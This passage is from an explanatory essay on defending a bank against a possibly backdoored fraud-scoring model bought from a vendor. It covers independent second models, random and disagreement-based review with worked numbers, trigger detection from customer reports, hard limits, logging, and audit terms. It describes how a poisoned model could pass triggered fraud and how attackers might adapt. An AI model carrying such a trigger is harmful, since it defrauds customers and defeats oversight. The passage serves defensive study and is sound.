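Code review also takes less work to repeat. A programmer who approved the last version can read just the lines that changed, whereas every tree in a retrained model may have changed. However, an auditor can prove that a property of a small tree model holds for every possible input, which is rare in ordinary code review. For example, the auditor might prove that three fields never lower the score by more than a certain amount.

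### Controls for what the audit misses

Since a backdoor might survive all of this, the bank also needs controls that still work when the vendor's score is wrong. One is a second model from a different company that shares no training data or base model with the first. If two vendors buy the same poisoned dataset, both models may learn the same trigger.

The second model doesn't have to be as good as the first. Suppose a thief has a trigger that always gets fraud past the first model, and a simple model trained on the bank's own payments catches 60% of those frauds. If the bank reviews every payment that either model flags, the thief's success rate falls from 100% to 40%. This also causes more false alarms, because the second model will flag some honest payments that the first would have approved.

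Random review of low-scored payments catches frauds that neither model flags, but it takes a lot of work. With 80% recall, the vendor's model misses 200 frauds in a million payments, so about one approved payment in 5,000 is fraudulent. The number of reviews, n, that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one comes from

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ = 0.95,

which gives n ≈ 15,000. At ten minutes per review, that is 2,500 hours of work to find what may be a single fraud, and it assumes that the reviewer always recognises one.

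Noticing a backdoor this way is even harder. The 50 triggered frauds would raise the daily number of missed frauds from 200 to 240. In 500,000 random reviews, the bank would expect to find 100 frauds without the backdoor and 120 with it. Chance alone shifts these counts by about ten either way, so even that many reviews would give only moderate evidence.

Reviewing payments the two models disagree on is much more efficient. If the second model flags 4,000 payments a day that the first approved, and 30 of them are triggered frauds, a random sample of about 400 from that group has a 95% chance of including one. A bank should still review a small random sample of all payments, because an attacker who knew both models could look for payments that neither would flag.

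For card payments, customers do much of the reviewing by reporting frauds. In the example, 50 of the day's 240 missed frauds would contain the same trigger. If the trigger is a fixed combination that normally occurs once in 10 million payments, counting the most common combinations among missed frauds would reveal it, possibly from a single day's frauds. However, the reports arrive late, and this method would not work against a signature-based backdoor, where every altered payment is different. It also doesn't work well for insurance claims, because nobody complains when an insurer pays a false claim. Insurers therefore have more reason to pay for random reviews.

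Hard limits reduce the loss even if the bank fails to identify any fraud. The bank might require extra confirmation for any order over £200 that goes to a new address, whatever its score. Fifty triggered orders of £640 would cost £32,000 a day, while 50 orders within the limit would cost at most £10,000. The thief could respond by placing more orders, so the bank also needs a limit on the total per card and per address. These limits should run in the bank's own software, where the vendor cannot change them, and a low score must not override them. Because they will inconvenience some honest customers, the bank cannot set them low enough to stop all fraud.

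The contract has to secure the access an investigation would need. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* points out that to investigate further, someone who has only inputs and outputs needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model. The bank should keep its own log of each payment's fields, score and model version. The vendor should agree to keep every released model, with the data, code and settings behind it, and to give notice before each update so the bank can test it first.

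Casper and colleagues suggest ways to protect the vendor's secrets during an audit. The auditor could inspect the model on the vendor's premises, or write tests using a mock version of the model and data and have the vendor run them on the real one. The second method relies on the vendor to run the tests honestly, so it suits a bank that worries about outside attackers more than one that suspects the vendor. Casper and colleagues also borrow written terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest from financial auditing. For a fraud model, those rules should prevent the vendor from choosing the auditor or deciding which findings the bank sees.
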